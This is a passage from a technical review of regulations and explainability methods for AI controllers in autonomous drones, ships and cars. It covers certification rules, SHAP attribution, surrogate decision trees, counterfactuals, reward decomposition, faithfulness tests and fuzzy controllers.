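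The FAA's main rules for autonomous delivery cover operations, not AI. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones currently need an individual waiver to fly where their pilot can't see them. In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing these waivers with general rules called Part 108. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning it specifies results and leaves companies some freedom in how to achieve them. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet technical standards the FAA has accepted. A company might satisfy such a standard with test results alone, even if it couldn't explain its detector.

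The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline for a final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft at low altitude. The dispute affects collision-avoidance software because engineers can't judge whether a drone turned correctly until they know which aircraft had to turn. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, before its contents were public.

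### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July and will remain voluntary for at least two years, according to Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* (2026). The code covers large cargo ships on international routes, so it does not apply to small survey boats or naval vessels.

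Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that, under the code, crew on board or remote should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions, and intervene or override it. To verify a change of course, a remote operator needs to see the other ships, the planned route and the age of the data, not just a message that the system is "avoiding traffic". The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore (PortCalls, *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*, 2026), and so has a strong interest in good displays.

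IMO (2026) calls the code goal-based. It requires autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ones but lets designers decide how to achieve this. This approach suits ships of very different sizes, but two flag states could accept different displays as sufficient for "understanding".

Large cargo ships already carry voyage data recorders, which store the radar picture and the sound on the bridge. If the crew is ashore, the most useful conversation may take place in a control room hundreds of kilometres away. Investigators would then need a recording from that room and a log of any delays in the link to the ship to establish what the operator could have known.

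### Driverless cars

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. The new UN Regulation 185 covers several types of vehicle, including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July as the expected date for the rules to take effect.

Manufacturers must submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the car stops for a person who steps out from behind a parked van, argue that its sensors detect the person early enough, and support this with test results. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more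 on safety cases, safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

A safety case explains, mainly to the approval authority, why the vehicle is safe in general, but it doesn't have to explain each decision the vehicle makes. Two other requirements in the draft rules help investigators. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, vehicles must record safety-relevant data about the driving system, and manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences.

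In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to approve a safety case before sale. Federal oversight depends more on what happens after sale. The 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes involving automated vehicles. California's vehicle code requires a driverless car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

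A recording of the thirty seconds before a collision would have covered the moments in which Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman in Tempe. It is less suited to the Cruise accident, where the most serious failure came after the first impact. It also does not preserve what a remote assistant saw after the collision.

### What the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has general rules on explanation, but it applies most of them to vehicles only indirectly. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically.

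Article 2 of the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An armed drone is therefore outside the Act, but the exclusion doesn't cover the sale of the same drone to a civilian survey company.

For civil aircraft, road vehicles and marine equipment, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to existing safety laws. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the first result. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 presentation by Waller, links parts of EASA's guidance to individual articles of the Act, including those on transparency and oversight. A drone manufacturer will therefore encounter Articles 13 and 14 mainly in the form that EASA gives them.

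The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk AI in products were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. For vehicles, the timing of the sector rules matters more than these dates.

### A cargo drone that avoids other aircraft

Suppose a company wants to certify a cargo drone that turns by itself to avoid other aircraft. One neural network detects the aircraft in camera images, and a second chooses the turn. A collision could kill people in the other aircraft, so NPA 2025-07 may exclude the function as potentially catastrophic. If the function is not excluded, the certifier's job will be very different for each network.

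The second network has a precise specification. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, describes an encounter as a state *s*, which includes the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the time to closest approach. Engineers calculate a score *Q* for every possible advisory *a* in that state, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

$$T(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

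In a simplified open-source version, the choices are to continue or to turn left or right, either gently or sharply. The full set of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a greatly reduced horizontal table takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but with some errors.

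Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a way to correct them. They run every entry in the table through the trained network *N* and save the entries it gets wrong in a small list of exceptions, *E*. In flight, the software checks the list first:

$$A(s)=\begin{cases}T(s)&\text{if }s\in E\\N(s)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the table had 10 million entries and the network got 97 per cent right, the list would contain the 300,000 entries it got wrong. Together, the network and the list always agree with the table at the points that engineers checked. A simplified version of this combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

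This guarantee has limits. Real encounters fall between the points in the table, so the certifier would want to know what happens there. The horizontal version assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet a second (61 metres a second), so a slower cargo drone would need a different table. Above all, the software can match the table perfectly and still be unsafe if the table assumes the drone turns faster than it can with a heavy load.

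The camera network has no such table, because nobody can list every image of an approaching aircraft. The certifier would probably ask for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What the certifier would check | What explaining a network would add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Speeds, weather, airspace and types of aircraft | Little |
| Risk assessment | What a missed or unnecessary turn could cause, and how often each may happen | Little |
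| Specification | Whether the table suits this drone, empty and loaded | Nothing, though engineers must justify the table's scores |
| Choice of turn | Agreement with the table, and behaviour between its points | Almost nothing |
| Detection | Training data, and results by light, background and type of aircraft | Possible hidden weaknesses |
| Monitors | Whether they detect unsuitable inputs and low confidence | Help in choosing what to monitor |
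| Operator | Display, training and trials in realistic conditions | A short reason for the turn, if time allows |
| Records | Inputs, outputs, software version and operator's actions | A way to investigate a failure later |
| Updates | Repeated tests after any retraining | Signs that the new version relies on different features |

Two aircraft flying head-on at 61 metres a second each close a three-kilometre gap in about 25 seconds, which might give the operator time for a short message. "Turning right, aircraft ahead" would tell her what to expect, but she would still need the other aircraft's position to judge whether the turn was correct.

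For drones, the certifier would also consider where the company plans to fly. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) ties the highest acceptable rate of loss of control to requirements for the design, staff and operation. A route over a large city near an airport would therefore need much stronger evidence than one over empty farmland.

### Where explanation adds something

Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. For the most serious hazards, 120magl puts the target at less than one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

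Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, can cover cases that nobody has tested. Christensen and colleagues describe how an early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of networks for ACAS Xu. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the network, and engineers must state each property precisely. Although they can specify that the drone must not turn towards an aircraft on its left, they can't write a formula for every arrangement of pixels that shows an aircraft.

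EASA also wants evidence that tests leave no gaps in the conditions for which a system is approved. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach, which is to divide those conditions into small boxes and check each one. If each variable is split into ten ranges, seven variables produce 10 million boxes, which a computer can handle, but 20 variables produce 100 billion billion.

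Runtime monitors have a different weakness. Suppose that most aircraft in the camera network's training images appeared against a bright sky, and the network learned to depend partly on that background. It might miss an aircraft in front of a dark hillside. The image's brightness would be within the approved range, and the network could be highly confident that no aircraft was there, so the monitor might not give a warning.

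Engineers could use an explanation to discover such a weakness and then test for it, as in the example of the tractors mistaken for military trucks. The explanation wouldn't need to be perfectly faithful, because the tests would show whether the weakness was real. The same effort would be largely redundant for the network that chooses the turn, since engineers have already compared its output with every entry in the table.

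*Explainable AI* (2026) argues for certification based on both performance and understanding, because performance alone reveals too little about how a system fails or who is liable. That is reasonable for the camera network, but a certifier should give more weight to an explanation that suggests a fault than to one that shows none. If a saliency map suggests that the network depends on the sky, engineers can check whether it does and retrain the network. But if the map highlights only the aircraft, the network may still have a weakness that the method can't detect, so the certifier should not let the company run fewer tests because of that result.

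## Explaining a learned controller after training

Each post-hoc method helps engineers answer a different question about a trained controller. For the delivery drone that swerved left, they could ask which inputs contributed to the swerve, what simple rule would produce the same swerve, what change would have kept the drone on its route, or what advantage turning offered.

| Method | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
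|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | One decision | Hides inputs in every combination and averages the effect | A score for each input | Hiding inputs creates situations that can't occur |
| Saliency map | One camera image | Measures how much each region affects the output | A heat map | People read a reason into a bright patch |
| Surrogate tree | Many recorded states and actions | Fits a tree that imitates the controller | Rules and simple formulas | The tree departs from the controller in rare, dangerous states |
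| Counterfactual | One decision | Searches for a small change that alters the action | "If the obstacle had been further away, the drone would have flown on" | The changed situation is physically impossible |
| Reward decomposition | A reward with named parts | Estimates the future reward from each part | Scores for safety, speed and so on | The scores don't show what the vehicle detected |

### Dividing the credit among inputs

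Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known way to do this is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the change in the controller's output. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

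*F* is the set of all *n* inputs, *C* is a group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the average output when only the inputs in *C* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in average output when input *i* joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that every order in which the inputs could join counts equally.

Suppose a drone controller takes two inputs, the distance to an obstacle and the direction of the goal, and outputs the probability of turning left. With both inputs hidden, the probability averages 0.2. Revealing only the obstacle distance raises it to 0.6, revealing only the goal direction raises it to 0.3, and revealing both raises it to 0.9. The obstacle distance adds 0.4 if revealed first and 0.6 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The goal direction adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7,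 the total rise in probability.

Two inputs form four possible groups, and each additional input doubles that number. Nine inputs form 512 groups, and 36 form about 69 billion. For each group, the computer also has to average the output over the values the hidden inputs could take.

That averaging causes a second problem for vehicles, because their inputs depend on each other. If a program replaces a ship's distance to the quay with a random value, the inputs may describe a ship that is touching the quay and in open water at once. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) raises this objection to SHAP, a popular family of Shapley approximations that assumes the inputs are independent. The scores may then depend on how the controller reacts to situations that never occur.

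*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method averages only over states that the policy visits, and it uses neural networks to avoid the full calculation. One network learns to estimate *v*(*C*) for any group of inputs, and a second learns to predict the Shapley values directly. After training, a single pass through the second network explains any decision.

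They tested the method on simple grid worlds and on Mastermind, the code-breaking game. In a version of Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, they could calculate the exact values, and the approximation's mean squared error fell below 0.01. Going from 24 to 36 inputs in larger versions multiplied the number of possible states by several thousand, but the second network still needed only 700,000 to 800,000 training updates. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states halved the total training time in the small game.

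The larger games had no exact values for comparison, so those results show that the training converges, but not that the explanations are right. Vehicles also have continuous states, such as position and speed. Beechey and Şimşek consider these difficult for their method because a record of past flights covers only a few of the states a policy might visit. The method's benefit for vehicles is therefore still mostly undemonstrated.

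### Heat maps and text for a drone

He and colleagues provided an early example of attribution on a flying vehicle. Their obstacle-avoiding policy received a depth image with far too many pixels to compute a SHAP value for each one, so they computed values for the visual features in the network's last image-processing layer. Each feature has a map of where in the image it responds. The researchers weighted these maps by the features' SHAP values and added them up to make a heat map.

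Users saw the heat map and a short text. According to the text, the drone began one simulated flight by slowing down, keeping its altitude and turning right, mainly because of the angle between its heading and the goal. At step 53, it slowed, climbed and turned right because of the image features, and the heat map highlighted the edge of a large stone. The method is fast enough to explain every decision this way during a flight.

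Engineers received plots that summarised 2,858 decisions from 20 flights and ranked the inputs by their average effect on each command. The angle to the goal had the largest average effect on steering. A second set of plots showed how an input's effect changed with its value, so an engineer could check that a larger angle led the drone to turn harder.

All these scores measure differences from a reference situation, in which the drone is stationary, the goal is 70 metres straight ahead and there are no obstacles. In that situation, the network's output was a right turn of 4.15 degrees a second, which neither an obstacle nor the direction of the goal could justify. The scores can't explain this turn because it is part of the baseline they are measured from. An engineer would have to notice it in the reference output.

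Many other saliency maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. This can fail, as a simple example from He and colleagues shows. In it, an output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2, a slight change in *x* has no effect, so the gradient is zero and *x* gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 took the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a drone is already turning as hard as it can to avoid a wall, moving the wall slightly would not change the turn, and a gradient map may leave the wall dark. SHAP avoids this particular error by comparing the situation with the reference.

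He and colleagues called attribution "pretty shallow" because it doesn't show how the network combines its inputs. They also admitted that some of their explanations didn't make sense. In those cases, either the explanation is wrong or the network is reacting to something it should ignore, and the heat map alone can't show which.

### Copying the policy into a tree

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the controller. To make one, engineers record many states together with the controller's action in each, and then fit a model, often a decision tree, to these examples. This is called policy distillation. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the controller's for the same inputs. One measure is the average gap over *N* test states,

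$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big|\pi(s_k)-f(s_k)\big|$$

where π is the original policy and *f* the surrogate. The smaller the gap, the higher the fidelity. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be unfaithful, because, as Rudin objected, it may reach the same outputs for different reasons.

If engineers train a decision tree only on the network's own flights, it learns what to do only along the network's usual routes. When the tree takes control, small errors lead the vehicle off those routes. A tree that steers two degrees too far left will be 3.5 metres off course after 100 metres, perhaps in a place the network never visited. Where the tree has no examples to follow, it makes larger errors and drifts further.

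Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, express the remedy as an objective:

$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_f}\big[\ell(\pi(s),f(s))\big]$$

Here ℓ is the penalty for disagreeing with the network, and *d*_f is the distribution of states that the tree reaches when it is in control. An earlier algorithm called VIPER puts this into practice by running the tree as the controller, recording the action the network would have chosen in each state, adding those answers to the training data and fitting the tree again. It also penalises a disagreement more heavily if the network predicts that it would lead to a much worse outcome.

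If the tree only explains the network, the network still controls the vehicle, so this drift matters less. But a good network's ordinary runs contain few near-crashes, which engineers particularly want explained.

Al-Tamari and Kadour chose a simpler way to collect difficult states. They added random noise to the network's actions, which pushed it close to failure, and recorded how it recovered. Their task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in control theory that is much simpler than steering a vehicle. They also gave the tree an extra input based on physics:

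$$\text{urgency}=\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta$$

The combined input adds the pole's angle, θ, to a constant multiple of its rate of fall, θ̇. A pole that leans left but is swinging back quickly may need no push. An ordinary decision tree checks one input at a time, so it would need many branches to account for both angle and rate, while a tree that uses the combined input needs only one.

The resulting tree was at most seven decisions deep, so it had no more than 128 leaves, or end points. Like the network, it balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But the network applied smooth, finely graded forces, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, which would wear out a real motor. A perfect success rate therefore doesn't prove high fidelity. Someone who read the tree to understand the network would get the broad strategy right but could wrongly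 conclude that the network constantly pushes the cart back and forth.

### The docking studies

Researchers in Norway tested surrogate trees on a more realistic problem, docking a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network had nine inputs, including the ship's position relative to the berth, its speed and the nearest obstacle. It controlled the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. After about six million training steps, it could dock the ship from up to 400 metres away.

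The trees in these studies have a linear formula in each leaf. The branches sort the situation into a region, such as "close to the berth and moving slowly", and the formula for that region calculates the thruster commands. The formula also provides the explanation, because each input's share of a command is the size of its term divided by the total size of all the terms. Suppose a thruster's force is 2 times the sideways distance to the berth minus 30 times the sideways speed. At 10 metres and half a metre a second, the terms are 20 and −15, so distance has a 57 per cent share and speed, which reduces the force, has 43 per cent.

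Gjærum and colleagues built the first tree in rounds, adding data from runs in which the tree itself had crashed the vessel. A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), made the tree use the inputs in a set order: first position and heading relative to the berth, then obstacles, then speeds. The table gives the average error of each tree's five commands as a percentage of each command's range.

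| How the tree was built | Leaves | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First study, inputs in any order | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Follow-up, inputs in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Follow-up, inputs in a set order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |
| Follow-up, inputs in a set order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |

The 100-leaf tree was more accurate than the 467-leaf tree, so the method of building a tree can matter more than its size. With the same method, going from 100 to 312 leaves reduced the errors by 17 to 28 per cent but gave the reader three times as many formulas. A larger tree isn't always more faithful, though. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* reports that cutting branches from a finished tree brought its predictions closer to those of the network it imitated.

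Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that even the 100-leaf tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole. A person can follow one path through it, which has at most 11 decisions, so the tree is useful for explaining single actions but gives only a limited view of the network's overall behaviour.

Some errors were also much larger than the averages. For one of the rear thrusters, the 312-leaf tree had an average error of 2.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.6 per cent, which suggests that it was usually very close and occasionally far off. Small errors in several commands can add up to a very different total force on the ship. The 467-leaf tree hit the edge of the harbour on one run that the network completed.

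The explanations are incomplete even when the tree matches the network well, because they use only the formula in the leaf and ignore the branches that led there. If a tree first checks whether the ship is within 20 metres of the quay and then applies a formula that contains only speed, the explanation attributes the output to speed alone. If the formula is a constant, there is no explanation.

Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. At every step, the tree produces 40 scores, one for each pairing of its eight inputs and five commands. Developers can study all of them as graphs after a run. Seafarers under time pressure see only four bars, for distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. To make these bars, the software adds up the absolute values of the scores, so a tall obstacle bar shows that the obstacle mattered, but not the direction of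 its effect on the ship. The researchers had not yet tested the displays on seafarers.

Speed is one reason to prefer trees. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied SHAP, trees and LIME to a docking network. Methods like LIME, which fit a new simple model around each decision, are often too slow to use while a vehicle is moving. A tree takes a long time to build but then explains decisions almost instantly.

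### What would have changed the action

People often want to know why a vehicle did one thing and not another. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For the delivery drone, the explanation might be that it would have flown straight on if the dark patch had been two metres further right.

*Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) used a tree to find such situations for the docking ship. The program starts from the leaf that contains the ship's current state and works outwards through neighbouring leaves. It searches each one for a state that is close to the current one, changes only a few inputs and leads to a clearly different action. It then gives that state to the original network, whose action completes the explanation.

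This last step makes the method more trustworthy than reading the tree alone, because the network would take that action in that state even if the tree is inaccurate. With a poor tree, the search might still miss a closer or more informative example. The search took 0.036 seconds on average for the ship, much less time than a person needs to read the result, a table of changes to many inputs and commands.

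Some of the situations the program finds are impossible. In a second test, the controller balanced a pendulum, and its inputs included the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's tip, *x* and *y*. For a pendulum of length 1, these must satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 1. If the tip is at (0.6, 0.8) and the program changes only *x*, to 0.7, the pendulum becomes 6 per cent longer. Replacing the two coordinates with an angle solved this problem. A similar change would be much harder for a ship, whose position, heading and distance to obstacles are linked in more complicated ways.

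*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places this work on the top rung of the "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is noticing patterns, the middle one is predicting the effects of actions, and the top one is imagining what would have happened otherwise. But the docking method shows only how the network would respond to a different input. To find out whether the ship would have hit the quay if it had turned right, an investigator would also need to simulate the ship, the water and the harbour.

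### Splitting the reward into named parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice by its expected benefits. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed dividing the reward into parts that people can name and keeping a separate account for each. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the vehicle can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, then

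$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),\qquad Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_{c,t}\Big]$$

where *r*_{c,t} is the reward from part *c* at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. The parts add up exactly because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Suppose the delivery drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its reward has parts for safety, speed and energy. The numbers here are invented.

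| Part | Left turn | Right turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Speed | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Energy | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | +3 |

The drone turns left because that action has the higher total. Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation as the shortest list of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the safety advantage of 5 outweighs the loss of 3 in speed, so it is enough to explain that the drone gave up some speed for a safer path, without mentioning energy.

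Many vehicle rewards are already sums of this kind. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) trains a simulated combat drone with separate terms for distance to the enemy aircraft, aiming, altitude, missile launch and a successful hit. The docking ship's reward has four terms. The penalty for approaching obstacles made the ship hesitate near its berth, because the quay counted as an obstacle, so the designers added a reward for getting closer to the berth. Separate scores for each term could have shown them the conflict directly, as a gain on one term and a larger loss on another.

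It is debatable whether reward decomposition is a post-hoc method. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) classes it as part of the agent's design, because the agent usually learns the separate scores during training. Engineers can also add it after training. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of an existing reward function and splits the function into named parts. Engineers can then estimate how much of each part the finished policy collects.

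Scores estimated afterwards describe the results of the policy's actions, and the policy may not have calculated anything similar when choosing them. The scores also don't show what the drone detected. If it mistakes a crane's shadow for a wall, the table will still show a large safety advantage for turning left.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the factor it identifies and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If a heat map highlights a shadow as the cause of a swerve, they can remove the shadow in a simulator and run the controller again.

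*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions, written for language models but useful here. "Agreement" requires an input's score to predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of changing that input. "Validity" rules out comparisons with unrealistic inputs. Gradient methods tend to fail agreement because the effect of a tiny change to a pixel poorly predicts the effect of removing a whole object. Methods that blank out parts of the image tend to fail validity because the network was not trained on such images.

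Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran some of the clearest tests on learned policies, using Atari video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, they first reviewed other researchers' use of saliency maps and found 46 claims about the behaviour of trained programs, only three of which had further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues found evidence against a popular claim about programs trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The programs often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and people concluded that they had learned to aim at tunnels because saliency maps highlight the area around the opening. If the claim were right, moving the tunnel sideways should have moved the bright patch with it, but the patch's strength depended heavily on where the tunnel was. When the researchers mirrored the whole scene, including the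 ball and paddle, the pattern still wasn't symmetrical.

In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player's character seemed brighter on the maps, which suggested that the program monitored for nearby threats. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no link between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness.

Despite these results, the maps may have been right about the pixels. A program may treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, and a map could show this correctly. The mistake was interpreting a bright patch as a human idea such as "aiming" or "avoiding enemies".

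*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) points to similar problems in explaining a neural network that plans delivery routes for vehicles. Disturbing the stop that an attribution method ranked most important changed the network's decision in about half of all steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test, yet they disagreed about which kind of information mattered most. An engineer could accept any of them as faithful and get a different explanation of the network from each.

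*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, and they did not help predict whether a change would push the output up or down. Knowing that an obstacle mattered is of little use to a driver if the explanation doesn't show whether it pushed the car left or right. Language models are very different from vehicle controllers, so the exact figures may not carry over.

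### What the methods have found

Post-hoc methods can reveal that a controller relies on something irrelevant, if engineers follow them up with experiments. In the video game Amidar, heat maps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's own character, though the score doesn't show where the enemies are. When Atrey and colleagues changed only the score, the program played worse, often because its character died early. It had come to depend on the number, much as a drone might come to steer partly by the clock printed in the corner of its camera image. The heat maps helped identify this dependence, but they looked much the same whether changing the score did a little harm or a lot, so engineers couldn't use them to judge how serious the problem was.

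In the docking work, the first tree differed most from the network on runs in which the network crashed the vessel, so disagreement between them may be another warning sign. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that software could compare the two during operation and alert a supervisor when they disagree. Disagreement might mean that the network has no good strategy for the situation, or that the tree was trained on too few examples of it. Before relying on these alerts, engineers would need to know how often they occur on runs that end safely.

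Ordinary testing revealed the main fault in He and colleagues' drone. The researchers retrained the network for outdoor flights and sent the drone around a real tree. It reached its goal, but its speed and steering commands oscillated, which they hadn't done in simulation. The researchers attributed the oscillation to differences between the simulator and the real world, such as how the aircraft moved and what images it received. Explanations of single decisions are poorly suited to finding this kind of fault, because each command may have a sensible reason, such as the edge of the tree, even when the sequence oscillates.

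Neither He and colleagues nor the docking researchers compared engineers who had explanations with engineers who had only test results, so their work can't show whether explanations catch faults that testing misses. For a fair trial, researchers would plant known faults, such as a detector that reacts to shadows, in several controllers and give two teams the same number of hours to find them. One team would use post-hoc explanations and the other would run more simulated flights. The trial should also include controllers with no planted faults, because a method that makes engineers suspicious of everything would lead them to every fault but waste most of their time on false alarms.

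## Controllers built to give their own reasons

Engineers can avoid many of the doubts about post-hoc explanations by building an interpretable controller from rules, goals or a tree of named actions. A newer approach is to train a neural network to write out its reasons as it drives or flies. These written explanations need testing like any others, because a network can produce a sensible explanation and a sensible path without using the explanation to choose the path.

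### A fuzzy rule worked by hand

Ordinary rules have sharp thresholds. If a drone turns for any obstacle within 5 metres, it swerves at 4.99 metres and does nothing at 5.01. Fuzzy logic replaces the threshold with a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so that an obstacle can be "near" to degree 0.6. Suppose a drone has two rules, with invented numbers:

1. If the obstacle is near and ahead, turn left at 40 degrees a second.
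2. If the obstacle is far, fly straight on.

A common choice for membership is a bell-shaped curve,

$$\mu(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *c* is the value that fits the word perfectly and σ sets how quickly the fit declines. Let *c* be 2 metres for "near" and 11 metres for "far", with σ at 3 metres for both. For "ahead", let *c* be 0 degrees and σ 20 degrees. An obstacle 5 metres away and 10 degrees to the right is then near to degree 0.61, far to degree 0.14 and ahead to degree 0.88.

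The strength of a rule is the product of its memberships. The first rule has a strength of 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.54, and the second has a strength of 0.14. The drone's turn is the average of the two outputs, weighted by strength:

$$\text{turn}=\frac{0.54\times40+0.14\times0}{0.54+0.14}\approx 32\text{ degrees a second}$$

At 8 metres, the same rules give a turn of about 7 degrees a second. An engineer who thinks 32 degrees a second is too sharp can see which numbers to change, and an operator can read the stronger rule as the reason for the turn. The rules don't show whether the detector was right about the obstacle.

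Fuzzy controllers also become hard to read as they grow. With three words for each input, such as "near", "medium" and "far", two inputs give 9 possible combinations and ten give 59,049.

### Fuzzy planners and fuzzy training

*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich et al., 2025) proposes a fuzzy mission planner for drone swarms at the German Aerospace Center. Its inputs, such as battery level, already have names. The planner would convert readings into words, for example by working out how far a 70 per cent battery counts as "sufficient" or "limited". It would then apply every relevant rule and combine the results into a recommendation. One rule postpones a task when the risk is high and the priority is low.

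Reinforcement learning would tune this planner by changing the range of values a word covers or the weight of a rule, but the rules would stay as experts wrote them. Özcan and colleagues admit that tuning could still make the system less intuitive. For instance, if training lowered the threshold for a "sufficient" battery to 35 per cent, an operator could read the rule correctly and still badly misjudge what the drone would do. They planned to test the design in simulation with operators of varying experience, but the paper reports no results, so it is only a proposal.

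A more recent system shows why it matters which part of a controller is fuzzy. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) trained a ground robot to reach targets among obstacles in four increasingly difficult settings. Their method has an actor, which chooses the robot's movements, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic is a fuzzy system with 600 rules, but the actor is a neural network. After training, a robot of this type needs only the actor, so the critic's rules can't be used to explain why the robot turned.

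The fuzzy critic did help with training. The robot learned first by imitating demonstrations and then by exploring. With an ordinary neural critic, its success rate began to fall about 40 episodes after it started exploring and eventually collapsed. With the fuzzy critic, the rate kept rising. Each fuzzy rule covers a small range of situations, so new experience in one range has little effect on the estimates for others.

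Qin and Zhao use two numbers inside the actor, one for safety and one for efficiency, to explain its decisions. At the start of a run in the hardest setting, safety was 0.46 and efficiency was 0.54. Close to the target, with obstacles nearby, they were 0.76 and 0.24. An operator could easily understand a display of these numbers. But the network that chooses the movement also receives a compressed version of the laser scan, so the two numbers could have little effect on its output. The paper shows that they change in sensible ways along the robot's route. To find out whether they affect the steering, someone would have to hold the scene fixed, change the numbers and see whether the robot moves differently.

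### Beliefs, desires and intentions

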